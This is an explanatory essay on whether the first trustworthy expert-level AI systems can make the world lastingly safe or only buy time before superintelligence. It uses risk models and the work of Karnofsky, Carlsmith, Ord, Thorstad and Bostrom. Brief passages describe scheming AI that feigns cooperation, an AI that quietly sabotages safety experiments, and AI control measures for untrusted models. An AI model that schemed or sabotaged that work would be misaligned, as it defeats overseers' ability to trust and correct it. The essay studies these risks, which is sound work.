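# Can early trustworthy AI make civilization lastingly safe, or only buy time?

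## The question and the terms it uses

People who fear that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity disagree about how much the first reliable AI systems of roughly human ability could do to prevent this. Some hope these systems will help make the world lastingly safe. Others are more sceptical and think they can only delay the point at which someone has to make far more powerful AI safe. The answer affects what a careful AI developer should do with a lead over its competitors and how hard governments should try to slow AI down.

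Suppose a company that cares about safety has AI systems about as able as top human experts, and has good reason to trust them. A competitor that takes fewer precautions is six months behind. The company can set many thousands of copies of its AI to work on tasks such as repairing insecure software, inventing ways for governments to inspect each other's data centres, and studying how to make the next generation of AI safe. After six months, the competitor will have equally able systems, which may not be trustworthy, and both firms will be able to go on to build something much more powerful. Can the company's AIs end the danger in that time, or can they only delay it?

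The six months are the company's lead time, which is how long a careful developer can spend on safety before a less careful one catches up. Holden Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *Racing through a minefield* that such a company may cause the catastrophe itself if it moves too fast, but if it moves too slowly, someone less cautious may cause it.

One existing plan for this situation is a draft roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. The roadmap assumes a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a reader's summary, its writers think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their advice, because so short a lead leaves too little time for safety work.

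### Capable and trustworthy

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and a clever one may hide this. An AI is scheming if it pretends to cooperate with its overseers while working towards its own aims. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. In his essay *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats it as a feedback loop in which better AI does better research, which produces still better AI. He also describes a competing safety loop, in which developers with safe access to capable AI can use it to improve their methods for building the next level of AI safely, their estimates of how dangerous that level would be, and their capability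 restraint, which is the ability to slow or refrain from AI development that is too dangerous. These improvements give them safe access to more capable AI, which they can use to improve the same things further. For the company in the example, much depends on whether the safety loop can outpace the capability loop or hold it back.

Early trustworthy AI, which the company has, means the first AI systems whose thinking is about as good as that of top human experts and that people can rely on to do what they ask, even when the work is hard to check. The nonprofit Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* suggests that such systems might run more than thirty times faster than humans. At that rate, each copy could do fifteen years of thinking in a six-month lead. However, experiments that need a lot of computing would not speed up in proportion, and the competitor's AIs will think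 just as fast once they exist.

Ability doesn't guarantee trustworthiness, or vice versa. A spell-checker is trustworthy but no help with the company's problem. An AI that could run a whole research department but would quietly spoil the safety experiments is capable and dangerous. The AI 2040 roadmap deliberately separates the two properties. It marks the point at which AI becomes able enough to take over AI research and safety work, and an AI can pass that point while badly misaligned. The developer still has to make it trustworthy, so in the roadmap the leading company stops there and uses most of its lead to do that.

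Developers can use a capable AI they don't trust by restricting what it can do, watching it closely and checking its output. These methods are called AI control. Carlsmith's "sweet spot" depends on this possibility. It is the range of ability in which AI can do a great deal for safety but, given the precautions around it, cannot yet disempower humanity. AI in that range is safe because it lacks the opportunity to do serious harm, even if its motives are bad. Early trustworthy AI, by contrast, would not do serious harm even if it had the opportunity.

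How much the company needs to trust the AI depends on the task. Some work is easy to check because the company can test whether a reported security hole lets an attacker in, and a computer can verify a formal proof line by line. Other work can't be checked this way. Suppose the AI recommends a new training method and predicts that it will keep a much smarter successor honest. Human experts may find the argument persuasive but have no way to test it before the successor exists. Strategic advice is also hard to test. If the AI says the company should spend four of its six months on safety and two on staying ahead, the company can't rerun those months with a different split to compare the results.

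An AI may fail its users on tasks like these by sabotaging the work on purpose. Carlsmith points out that it can also fail them without sabotage, because a developer who cannot tell good work from bad cannot get good work out of a system capable of it. Honest motives remove the danger of sabotage but do not solve this evaluation problem. Redwood Research therefore asks that the AI not only be free of scheming but also be competent and faithful on messy, conceptually confusing questions, including questions in fields where feedback is poor or missing. The developer can train and test the AI mainly on work that somebody can check, and has to hope that its good conduct carries over to the rest.

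People can come to trust AI gradually. Redwood Research describes partial deference, in which humans rely on AI for some tasks and keep doing or supervising others. For example, if the AIs are safe to rely on for everything except strategy, people can keep making the strategic decisions until later systems can be trusted with those too.

The distinction between checkable and uncheckable work matters for the company's question because both kinds include useful tasks. According to the roadmap, much of the work on technology for verifying international agreements is checkable or suits contests in which one team attacks what another has built. Redwood Research considers the task of making reliance on later, smarter AI go well to be open-ended, with results that people cannot effectively check. Buying time means delaying the arrival of dangerous AI so that more safety work can be done first. The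 company could therefore have AI that is excellent at buying time and still not know whether to believe what that AI says about superintelligence.

### Three answers

The most hopeful answer is that early trustworthy AI can help secure the world by strengthening defences, agreements and safety research until the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low.

The sceptical answer is that early trustworthy AI only gives civilization more time, because somebody will eventually build superintelligence and everything will then depend on whether that system is aligned.

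A third answer is that early trustworthy AI can secure the world, but only by aligning its successors. Each generation would build a more capable one that is at least as trustworthy, until the systems on the careful side can deal with any competitor.

In his longer 2022 analysis, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky gives a careful AI company two jobs. The first is to stop misaligned AI of roughly human ability, which less careful developers may release. The second is to keep AI aligned as its ability passes the human level, by using safe systems in the research that leads to more advanced ones. People who give different answers to the question can agree that trusted AI would greatly help to stop misaligned AI of its own level, but they disagree about what happens beyond that level. Those who give the hopeful answer see alignment past the human level as one line of work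 among several, which good defences and firm agreements can make less urgent. Sceptics see it as the main difficulty and think that success against near-human AI does nothing to solve it. Those who look to successors agree that it is the main difficulty, but think that AIs can overcome it.

This depends partly on whether alignment is one problem or many. Karnofsky dislikes talk of "solving" alignment as if it happened at a single point. He expects a number of alignment problems, for systems of different capabilities. If he is right, each success provides a more capable AI assistant for the next attempt, which favours the third answer. If AI instead goes from expert level to superintelligence in one large jump, the company's success with its present systems is weak evidence about the next ones, which strengthens the sceptic's case.

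Carlsmith also describes people with a darker view, who expect AI labour to remain unhelpful or unsafe until humans make radical progress on alignment without it. On that view, the company in the example is mistaken to think it has trustworthy AI. The three answers compete only if the view is wrong, or once humans have made that progress.

An aligned AI can still serve someone who wants to rule the world. Karnofsky argues that even when the risk from misaligned AI is low, people and governments may use advanced technology to seize power and make bad conditions permanent. Making civilization lastingly safe therefore requires existential security, not just the defeat of misaligned AI. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, and existential security is a state in which that risk is low and stays low.

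### How the question took shape

An early version of the question comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would need a "stable period" in which to work out what it wants and solve the full alignment problem. Before that, it would have to end the "acute risk period", in which the threat of catastrophe forces people to make decisions under time pressure. MIRI thought humanity would most likely do this with a technology that early AI helped to develop. It wanted that AI to have only the abilities the job required, because it expected every further ability to make alignment harder. Some readers took this sequence for MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explained that MIRI had described the course of events it would find least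 surprising if things went well, and that it was not trying to build such a system itself.

In this early account, the first aligned AI buys time, which lets people solve the harder problem later. The account therefore doesn't fit neatly under any one of the three answers. Whether it describes a rescue or a delay depends on how stable the intervening period is.

MIRI has since moved towards the more pessimistic view. According to a later strategy update, it made policy a main objective in 2023, after public discussion of extinction risk had made government action look more likely. Carlsmith reports that by early 2024 MIRI's leaders thought humanity should enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment.

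In 2022, Karnofsky had considered the question in a setting close to the present. He imagined an AI company with a lead of six months to two years, an international agency that monitors its competitors, and a world otherwise much like today's. He listed many modest uses of safe AI, from repairing software to enforcing agreements, rather than one decisive technology. Carlsmith and the research organisation Forethought developed that approach in 2025. Carlsmith argued that many separate improvements by many people can achieve what others had expected a single dramatic act to achieve. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* proposed speeding up AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and safety research, because a gain of even a few months might bring a protective capability into use before the dangerous capability it guards against. In Forethought's view, around 30 percent of people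 working on existential risk should already be focusing on this.

By 2026 the discussion had divided along the same lines as the example. Redwood Research examined what it would take to let AIs manage the risk themselves, including building their successors, which the field calls a handoff. The AI Futures Project emphasised delay. On 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the group's position as being that people cannot prevent superintelligence for ever but can slow its development until the world is ready. In the scenario AI 2040, the American and Chinese governments hold it off until 2040. An interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, lists "buy time" as the first of the plan's four principles. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that this means banning rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research.

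### How near such systems are

The AI 2040 roadmap offers a scale for judging how close early trustworthy AI is at the end of 2026. The lower mark is the point at which AI makes the labour that goes into AI research about three times as productive. AI 2040 expects that around this point AI becomes very useful for speeding up safety work and scheming becomes a serious concern. The higher mark is an AI able enough to automate AI research and the continuing technical work on safety, once developers have aligned it and filled narrow gaps in its skills. AI 2040 places the present below the lower mark, in a phase of preparation, so by its estimate nobody yet has what the company in the example has. That may change soon, since in AI 2040 superintelligence arrives in 2030 if the two governments do nothing, and AI would have to pass both marks before then. These are judgements by people who build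 scenarios, in a document they call a very rough draft. The marks also measure only ability, so an AI could pass the higher one on schedule while its developers still had no good reason to trust it.

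## What existential security requires

*The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord about threats to humanity's survival, describes existential security as risk that "is low and stays low". The company in the example could fall short of this even if its AIs made the next ten years far safer, because security would also depend on all the years after that, including those in which the company no longer existed.

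A risk can stay low every year and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, so a more exact definition uses total risk. A civilization is existentially secure if the probability that it ever suffers an existential catastrophe is small. That probability need not be zero, and Ord thinks that trying to reach zero could do harm. He compares total risk to a budget that nobody can top up, so each generation has to leave enough for all the later ones.

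The EA Forum's *Existential security*, a reference page on a website about how to do the most good, describes two strands in Ord's approach. The first is to preserve humanity's potential by getting through the most pressing dangers of the next few decades. The second is to protect that potential by building lasting safeguards, so that later dangers don't bring civilization down either. The company's AIs could work on both at once, helping to preserve humanity's potential by repairing the software that runs power stations and to protect it by designing an agency that would notice an unfamiliar danger in 2150.

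Security is only the first phase of Ord's plan. In the second, the long reflection, people who no longer face urgent threats work out what sort of future would be best, and in the last they bring it about. MIRI's "stable period" has much the same purpose as the long reflection. If the measures that made people safe also settled what their future would be, they would have nothing left to decide in the long reflection.

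### How risk adds up over time

Divide the future into decades, and let h_t be the probability of an existential catastrophe in decade t, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through the first T decades is

S = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T).

In one hypothetical world, existential risk stays at 1 percent per decade, while in another it starts at 5 percent and halves every decade.

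| Chance of surviving | Steady world | Improving world |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 99% | 95% |
| 100 years | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 years | 0.004% | 90% |
| For ever | 0% | 90% |

The improving world is five times as dangerous at the start, and over the first century as a whole it is no safer than the steady world. After that, it has almost no risk left, while the steady world still faces about a 10 percent chance of catastrophe every century. Security therefore depends much more on the trend of risk than on its present level. Someone who thinks a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is too high to count as security could still call the improving world secure after fifty years, when the total remaining risk is about 0.3 percent.

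Ord gives a similar example in centuries. If the risk stayed at 1 percent per century, civilization would last another hundred centuries on average, about 5 percent of the time humanity has existed. If instead the risk began at 1 percent and fell by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be just over 90 percent.

In both of the improving cases, the risks add up to 10 percent, however long the list becomes. More generally, civilization keeps some chance of surviving forever only if the sum of all future risks is finite. A slow decline in risk may not be enough. If the risk were 5 percent in the first decade, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third and so on, the sum would grow without limit and the chance of survival would fall toward zero, though it would still be about even after ten million years. The future may not be endless, however.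 If some physical limit ends it after a trillion years, a constant risk of one in a hundred trillion per year would add up to only about 1 percent. No one claims that risk is anywhere near that low today, so it would still have to fall a long way.

Ord gives two reasons to think people could keep lowering the risk without working harder and harder. Some work done once reduces risk in many later periods, such as founding a lasting institution or learning how catastrophes happen. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, in which case new ones will eventually stop arriving.

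### Thorstad's challenge

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good grounds for expecting such a fall. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model of Ord's in which the risk of extinction is a constant r per century and every century is worth the same. The expected value of the future, counted in centuries, is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

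Civilization's expected future is long only if existential risk is very low. A risk of 20 percent per century gives an expected future of 4 centuries, a risk of 10 percent gives 9, and a risk of 0.1 percent gives nearly a thousand.

In this model, making one century safer achieves surprisingly little. Suppose people halve this century's risk from 20 to 10 percent, but the risk in each later century stays at 20 percent. The chance of keeping this century and the 4 expected after it rises by 10 percentage points, which adds half a century to the expected future. Halving a risk of 2 percent also adds half a century, because the smaller gain in safety protects a longer future. Removing all of one century's risk adds only one century, whatever the initial risk.

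Even a permanent tenfold reduction in existential risk may not make civilization lastingly safe. If the company's AIs cut the risk in every future century from 20 percent, the level many pessimists fear, to 2 percent, civilization would still last only about 4,900 years on average.

The future looks much better if high risk is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" between when a civilization discovers dangerous technology and when it learns to control it. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, accepts that reducing risk now could be enormously valuable if this time is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if risk is 20 percent per century during the time of perils and 0.1 percent per century afterwards. If the perils last two centuries, the cut is worth 16 centuries. If they last ten,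 it is worth about 3, and if they last fifty, it is worth a tenth of a century, because almost no civilization would survive fifty such centuries.

Thorstad asks whether reducing existential risk matters vastly more, ethically, than causes such as reducing poverty. People who value the future differently can still use his result, because it also shows how long civilizations last under different patterns of risk. Security requires a large and lasting fall in risk, so a modest one isn't enough even if it is permanent. Anyone who predicts such a fall also has to explain what would cause it.

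Sagan and Ord hope that risk will fall as humanity becomes wise enough to handle its powers. *High risk, low reward* objects that they say little about how humanity would become wiser or how much this would reduce risk. Thorstad takes greater international unity as an example. Several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people, so if one of them merged into a world government, its leaders would care for at most twenty times as many people as before. That might make them take existential risk more seriously, but he thinks risk has to fall by far more than this could explain.

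Another is wealth. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which existential risk rises with consumption and falls with the output of a safety sector. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they move resources into safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but he doubts it for several reasons. Most people who fear extinction blame technology rather than consumption, and the model treats the two very differently. Some safety technology is also dangerous, since a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. The result also assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, when in reality each country would rather leave the expense to others.

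Settling other planets would protect against natural disasters, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand, compared with a total risk of one in six. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence able to take over the Earth would have much trouble with a few colonists on Mars. In the online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter replied that a pandemic would be unlikely to reach a distant settlement with airlocks before anyone there noticed people dying on Earth. That is a fair point about pandemics, but it does little to answer Thorstad's doubt about AI.

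In 2022, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". In his later paper, he says only that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

### Replies, and the appeal to AI

Several of Thorstad's critics object to assuming constant risk. Nobody knows the true rate, and uncertainty about it changes the result. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent per century. Applying the formula to the average risk, about 5 percent, gives an expected future of 19 centuries. But applying it to each rate separately gives 9 and 999 centuries, which average 504. A civilization that survived 50 centuries would also have good evidence that its risk had been the lower one all along.

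This is a strong reply about the value of the future, but it does less to show that the world can be made secure. In the example, there is still an even chance that the risk is 10 percent and civilization is doomed. The average is better because the world may already be safe, but the company wants to know whether its AIs can make the world safe if it isn't.

Another objection is that some dangers arise only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that superintelligence may be such a danger, unlike asteroids or nuclear war, which threaten people for as long as they are exposed. But it adds that some risk may remain after the first superintelligence unless a benign one gains a lasting advantage over others.

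Thorstad and his critics also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. He thinks it would be strange for a quantity to rise sharply, then fall to almost nothing and stay there forever, and that without a specific argument we should give this less than a one-in-a-million chance. A commenter replied that the strange part is the sharp rise, which anyone who fears extinction this century already accepts. After the rise, the commenter argued, risk must either stay high or come down, and neither is obviously the default. Another commenter noted that risk might also rise and fall repeatedly. These arguments can't settle much without an account of the technology that causes the danger. Thorstad asks why risk should decline if technology drives it and technology keeps advancing.

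Many people who expect existential risk to decline would say that AI will cause the decline. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad mentions the idea that AI could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk, but he sets it aside because it raises too many further questions. In the online discussion, he also grants that without superintelligent AI it is harder to explain why risk would fall permanently without flaring up again occasionally. His challenge therefore doesn't rule out lasting safety, but it makes the case for lasting safety depend mostly on what AI can do.

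The researcher Carl Shulman gives the most concrete account of how risk might approach zero within a few centuries. In a 2022 comment reproduced in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, he expects cheap sensors, barriers and sterilization to defeat biological attacks, and aligned AI to block misaligned AI. He also thinks advanced technology could make policies extraordinarily stable, so that the same AI police systems might enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He argues that civilization's life expectancy is enormous if it has a better than even chance of reaching such a condition. These mechanisms are more definite than wisdom, but the comment only lists what he expects and doesn't show that any of the mechanisms will work.

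Thorstad has separately criticised the singularity hypothesis, in an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety. The hypothesis holds that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence. He complained that some defenders now retreat to the weaker claim that AI will keep improving until it reaches human ability, which he said would need its own discussion. The hopeful answer needs only the weaker claim, since early trustworthy AI is about as able as top experts. If he is right to doubt the singularity hypothesis, the third answer is somewhat less appealing because successors would arrive more slowly, but the superintelligence people fear would also be further away.

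David Bernard (2023), in a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, took the appeal to AI apart. He found 18 premises that someone might need in order to conclude that reducing existential risk, above all from AI, is overwhelmingly valuable. Several concern ethics or the quality of future lives, which matter less here. Five concern whether aligned AI would bring risk down and keep it down:

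- It is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
- It stops misaligned AI that somebody builds later.
- It remains aligned indefinitely.
- No malicious person or group ever controls it.
- No unknown danger destroys civilization anyway.

If each of the five premises independently had a 75 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 24 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be 59 percent. Bernard warns against taking this sort of multiplication too seriously, and the premises are clearly related, since an AI able to stop every misaligned rival could probably do a lot about pandemics too. Some premises could also be unnecessary, for example if good institutions can notice and replace an AI whose aims have drifted. The list is most useful as a guide to what could go wrong after an apparent success.

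### Five tests for an end state

Each of these failures would keep h_t from falling or would itself be a catastrophe. So anyone who proposes a lasting condition of the world as the answer to AI risk should be able to show that it meets five requirements.

1. It stops new builders of unaligned superintelligence. One aligned system doesn't prevent someone else from building a misaligned one, and this may get easier as computing becomes cheaper. If somebody has a one-in-a-thousand chance of evading the controls each year, the chance that it happens within a thousand years is 63 percent.
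2. It survives the replacement of its own institutions and AIs. Governments change, officials retire and newer AI systems take over from older ones. At each change the successor has to preserve the protection. If each handover succeeds 99 percent of the time, the chance of getting through a hundred of them is 37 percent, as in the steady world.
3. It handles dangers other than AI. Bernard reports that Ord gave AI a chance of about 10 percent of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century, and gave engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made dangers about 3 percent each. A treaty that removed the whole risk from AI would leave the others in place. It would also do nothing about the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future invention may make devastation the default outcome.
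4. People can correct its errors. Nobody can list every future danger, and some of the safeguards will rest on mistakes. The people who design the system will also have made it before the long reflection, when they had the least idea of what it should protect.
5. It is not itself a permanent dystopia. A world of lasting misery or oppression is a failure even if nobody dies.

The need for a lasting state is in some tension with the need for a correctable one. Rules that no one can change will outlast bad leaders, but they will also preserve any mistakes they contain. If people can change every rule, a later majority may abolish the ban on dangerous AI. A commenter on Thorstad's work suggested that lasting political stability requires extremely robust systems that correct their own errors. He thought humans organised in new ways might form such systems, but not with anything like present institutions.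 A state can at least make some rules harder to change than others, as constitutions do, but no one knows how well this would work over thousands of years.

A stable world tyranny is a hard case because it can meet the more familiar requirements well. One government could use obedient AI to conquer every other country and then watch every laboratory and data centre on Earth. No one could then build an unaligned superintelligence without its permission. It would have no rivals to fight a nuclear war against, and its surveillance could find both hidden computers and people making pathogens. Past dictatorships have often been weakest when the ruler died, but Shulman's AI police would enforce a dictator's orders as well as they would enforce a treaty, and they could continue after his death.

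This regime fails because it silences the people best placed to point out mistakes, so nobody can correct it. If it is truly permanent, it also destroys most of what humanity could have become. Its founding is then an existential catastrophe that the safety of later centuries can't make up for, though the regime might count as a great success if existential risk meant only extinction. This affects the choice between plans even when tyranny is only a possible side effect. A plan to end AI risk that has a one-in-ten chance of producing such a regime carries as much existential risk at once as the improving world does over its whole future.

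If the tyranny were temporary, humanity might keep its potential, but the tyranny's protections may collapse with it, leaving people free again to build dangerous AI. A more attractive version is an emergency government that promises to keep the peace during the long reflection and then step down. Whether that would be acceptable depends on who could enforce the promise. If the only force able to remove the government is the AI that obeys it, people outside the government would have to trust it to step down voluntarily.

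## When bought time lowers total risk

A delay can lower the total risk over all future time, even though it eventually ends. Whether it does depends on what people do during the delay and how dangerous that period is.

"Buying time" can mean three things. The company in the example might delay its rival, perhaps by stopping thieves from copying its models, which lengthens its lead. It might help governments slow the whole field, including itself. Or it might get more safety work out of each month by having thousands of AIs do the research that a few hundred people did before. If the AIs get four times as much done, six months of work equals two years at the old pace, although dangerous AI arrives no later.

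In a later essay on restraint, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, uses the term "burning a lead" for a developer slowing down alone and using its lead to work on safety. A cautious firm can do this without anyone's permission, but only for as long as the lead lasts. If the firm drops out of the race, it can still publish safety research, but the developers who stay in remain as dangerous as before. Carlsmith adds that time would still matter if AIs did all the alignment work, because they too would need enough time to do it before each new generation of AI.

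Slowing the whole field requires several countries or companies to cooperate. Carlsmith gives an example in which they might, although many people assume that each would cheat. Suppose a government believes that the risk of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival rushes, the government has reason to rush too. If the rival goes slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, so even a selfish government may prefer to wait. The example works only if both governments believe something like these figures, because one that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush whatever the other does.

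### State risk and transition risk

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways danger can depend on time. State risk accumulates as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as countries keeping nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes once, during a change such as the building of the first superintelligence. Bostrom called this "step risk", and Ord later introduced the more common term "transition risk".

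Waiting adds to state risk and may reduce transition risk. The same trade-off appears outside AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the EA Forum, mentions geoengineering projects that might permanently end the danger from climate change but could cause a catastrophe if botched. More years of study would make such a project safer, but warming would continue in the meantime.

### A model of waiting

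A small model shows how the two kinds of risk combine. All its figures are assumptions chosen for illustration. Suppose the world waits T years and then somebody builds superintelligence. The chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is

S(T) = e^(−hT) × (1 − p(T)).

Here h is the state risk per year, and p(T) is the transition risk after T years of waiting. Safety research brings the transition risk down from its starting level p₀ towards a floor p_min that no amount of research can remove:

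p(T) = p_min + (p₀ − p_min) × e^(−kT).

The number k is the speed of safety progress. Let p₀ be 40 percent, p_min 5 percent and h 1 percent a year. With k at 0.2, each year of research removes about 18 percent of the transition risk that research can still remove.

| Years waited | Survival, no safety progress (k = 0) | Survival, k = 0.2 | Survival, k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
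| 1 | 59% | 66% | 71% |
| 2 | 59% | 70% | 78% |
| 5 | 57% | 78% | 86% |
| 10 | 54% | 82% | 85% |
| 20 | 49% | 77% | 78% |
| 50 | 36% | 58% | 58% |

With k at 0.2, the best wait is about ten years, roughly the length of the slowdown in AI 2040, and it raises the chance of survival from 60 to about 82 percent. After that, the state risk from each year of waiting outweighs the gain in safety. If AI labour speeds up research enough to double k, the best wait falls to about seven years and the chance of survival rises to about 87 percent. If k is zero, every year of waiting lowers the chance of survival.

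The best time to stop waiting is when the transition risk falls to (h + k × p_min)/(h + k), which is about 9.5 percent when k is 0.2. This threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk, so a world that began with a transition risk of 80 percent should also go ahead at 9.5 percent, but it would need about 14 years to get there. Its chance of survival would be 79 percent, compared with 20 percent if it didn't wait.

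The company's own position looks worse because it has six months rather than ten years. At k = 0.2, six months raises survival only from 60 to 63 percent. The company's AIs would have to make safety research twenty times as fast to reduce transition risk as much in six months as ten years would have. Survival would then be about 90 percent, since such a short wait adds hardly any state risk. This is conceivable at the thirtyfold speed Redwood Research suggests, unless slow experiments hold the research back.

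The model treats the yearly risk h as fixed, although h includes the chance that a reckless competitor builds superintelligence during the wait. If h were 10 percent, the best wait would be about six months and would raise the chance of survival by only a quarter of a percentage point. A company that uses up its lead by waiting does not reduce the danger from competitors, but an agreement that holds everyone back does. If h were 0.1 percent, the best wait would be more than twenty years and the chance of survival would reach 93 percent.

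Whoever ends the delay also has to use what people learned during it. Suppose ten years of excellent research cut the careful company's transition risk to about 10 percent, but a firm that ignored the research builds superintelligence first. The chance of survival is then 54 percent, the same as if nobody had done any research. A delay lowers risk lastingly when it produces knowledge that others can use, or institutions that make them use it, and when these outlast the delay.

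Buying time can therefore have a lasting benefit, even if the sceptic is right that somebody must still build and align superintelligence one day. If waiting lowers the risk of that step from 40 percent to 10, civilization keeps the benefit for good, because it takes the step only once. The sceptic has a better argument if research can lower the risk only slightly. If research could not bring it below 35 percent, the best wait would be about two and a half years, and it would improve the chance of survival by less than half a percentage point.

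The EA Forum essay uses nearly the same model without a floor, and concludes that the best time to build superintelligence depends on who decides. If the transition risk falls by 10 percent a year and the state risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should go ahead once the transition risk is down to about 1 percent. But a government afraid of nuclear attack might put its own risk of destruction at 1 percent a year, in which case its best chance of survival is to go ahead at about 9 percent. Publishing a safety technique that cuts the transition risk from 15 percent to 8 percent could then tempt that government to build superintelligence years before humanity would want it to. If safety progress also makes people more willing to take risks, it reduces total risk less than the model implies.

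### Whether faster progress is safer

Some economists argue that faster technological progress usually improves civilization's chances of survival. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a model in which the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Civilization passes through each level of technology once, and the longer it stays at a level, the more total risk it faces there. If the risk at a level is 1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe is about 18 percent over twenty years and about 10 percent over ten.

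If technology eventually becomes safe, faster progress reduces the total risk civilization faces before then. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster does no harm. Standing still is the worst choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sets the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is today, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such setbacks kept happening, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

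This gives no reason to think technology will become safe, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add to their model a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. As in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, growing wealth leads to more spending on safety, so risk first rises and then falls. But in the new model, better technology raises risk directly unless policy changes. This is meant to answer Thorstad's objection that the earlier model attributed risk to consumption. His doubt about optimal spending is still reasonable, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

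Their answer is less definite when the danger comes from introducing new technologies, which is closer to the case of superintelligence. If each new technology carries a fixed risk of catastrophe, the total risk depends on how many are introduced, not how quickly. But if the yearly risk grows with the square of the speed of progress, because people are less careful when they do many dangerous things at once, speed matters. Doubling it quadruples the yearly risk but halves the years of exposure, so the total risk doubles.

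In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the least risky growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. The business newsletter 2PM goes much further in *Strategy* (2026), telling executives that slowing technological progress usually makes civilization more likely to fail. That claim doesn't follow for a slowdown limited to AI, because the economists' main results concern changing the speed of everything at once, including protective technology.

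Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves describe an exception, in which the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks over time, because policies and protective tools keep improving however fast the dangerous technology advances. In one version of their example, technology grows with the square root of time, and civilization has about a 14 percent chance of lasting forever. The chance is zero if technology instead grows with time to the power 1.5, and 37 percent if technology stands still.

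Those who want to buy time hope for this case, where safety improves while dangerous AI is delayed. The economists' main model fits better if safety improves only as AI advances. Alignment research partly fits both cases. During a pause, people can write treaties and study present systems, but they cannot study a more advanced system until somebody builds it.

### Timing for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have about 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. On those figures, building superintelligence now is better for them than never building it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent. Bostrom compares building it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal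 condition.

He finds that when people can also choose to wait, the best delay is usually short. If the initial risk is low, they should go ahead at once. If it is higher, the best wait is usually a number of years below ten. An early launch is favoured when safety progress is very fast, because the risk is soon low, or very slow, because waiting gains so little. The small model above shows the same pattern, and its best wait is longest, at about 16 years, when k is near 0.05.

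Bostrom is impatient largely because he counts the deaths that occur during the wait. A remaining life of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of about 2.5 percent a year, nearly all of it from disease and old age. Putting that figure into the small model in place of h shortens the best wait from ten years to six. But these deaths, terrible as they are, don't endanger humanity's future, so they don't belong in a calculation of existential risk. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk and might never return to it.

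Bostrom's account of when safety work is most productive applies to both questions. Before anyone has artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human ability across the board, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its help. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out. In his model, the best policy for a wide range of risks is to pause for months or a few years after AGI exists and before anyone deploys it fully. Sometimes it is also best to reach AGI sooner, so that the productive phase starts earlier.

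In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That description fits Bostrom's advice about the years before AGI better than his advice about the period just after it. If Bostrom is right about the phases, the company in the example already has the kind of AI that makes extra time most valuable, and six months now could be worth as much as several years earlier on. However, Bostrom assumes these phases and has no measurements to support them.

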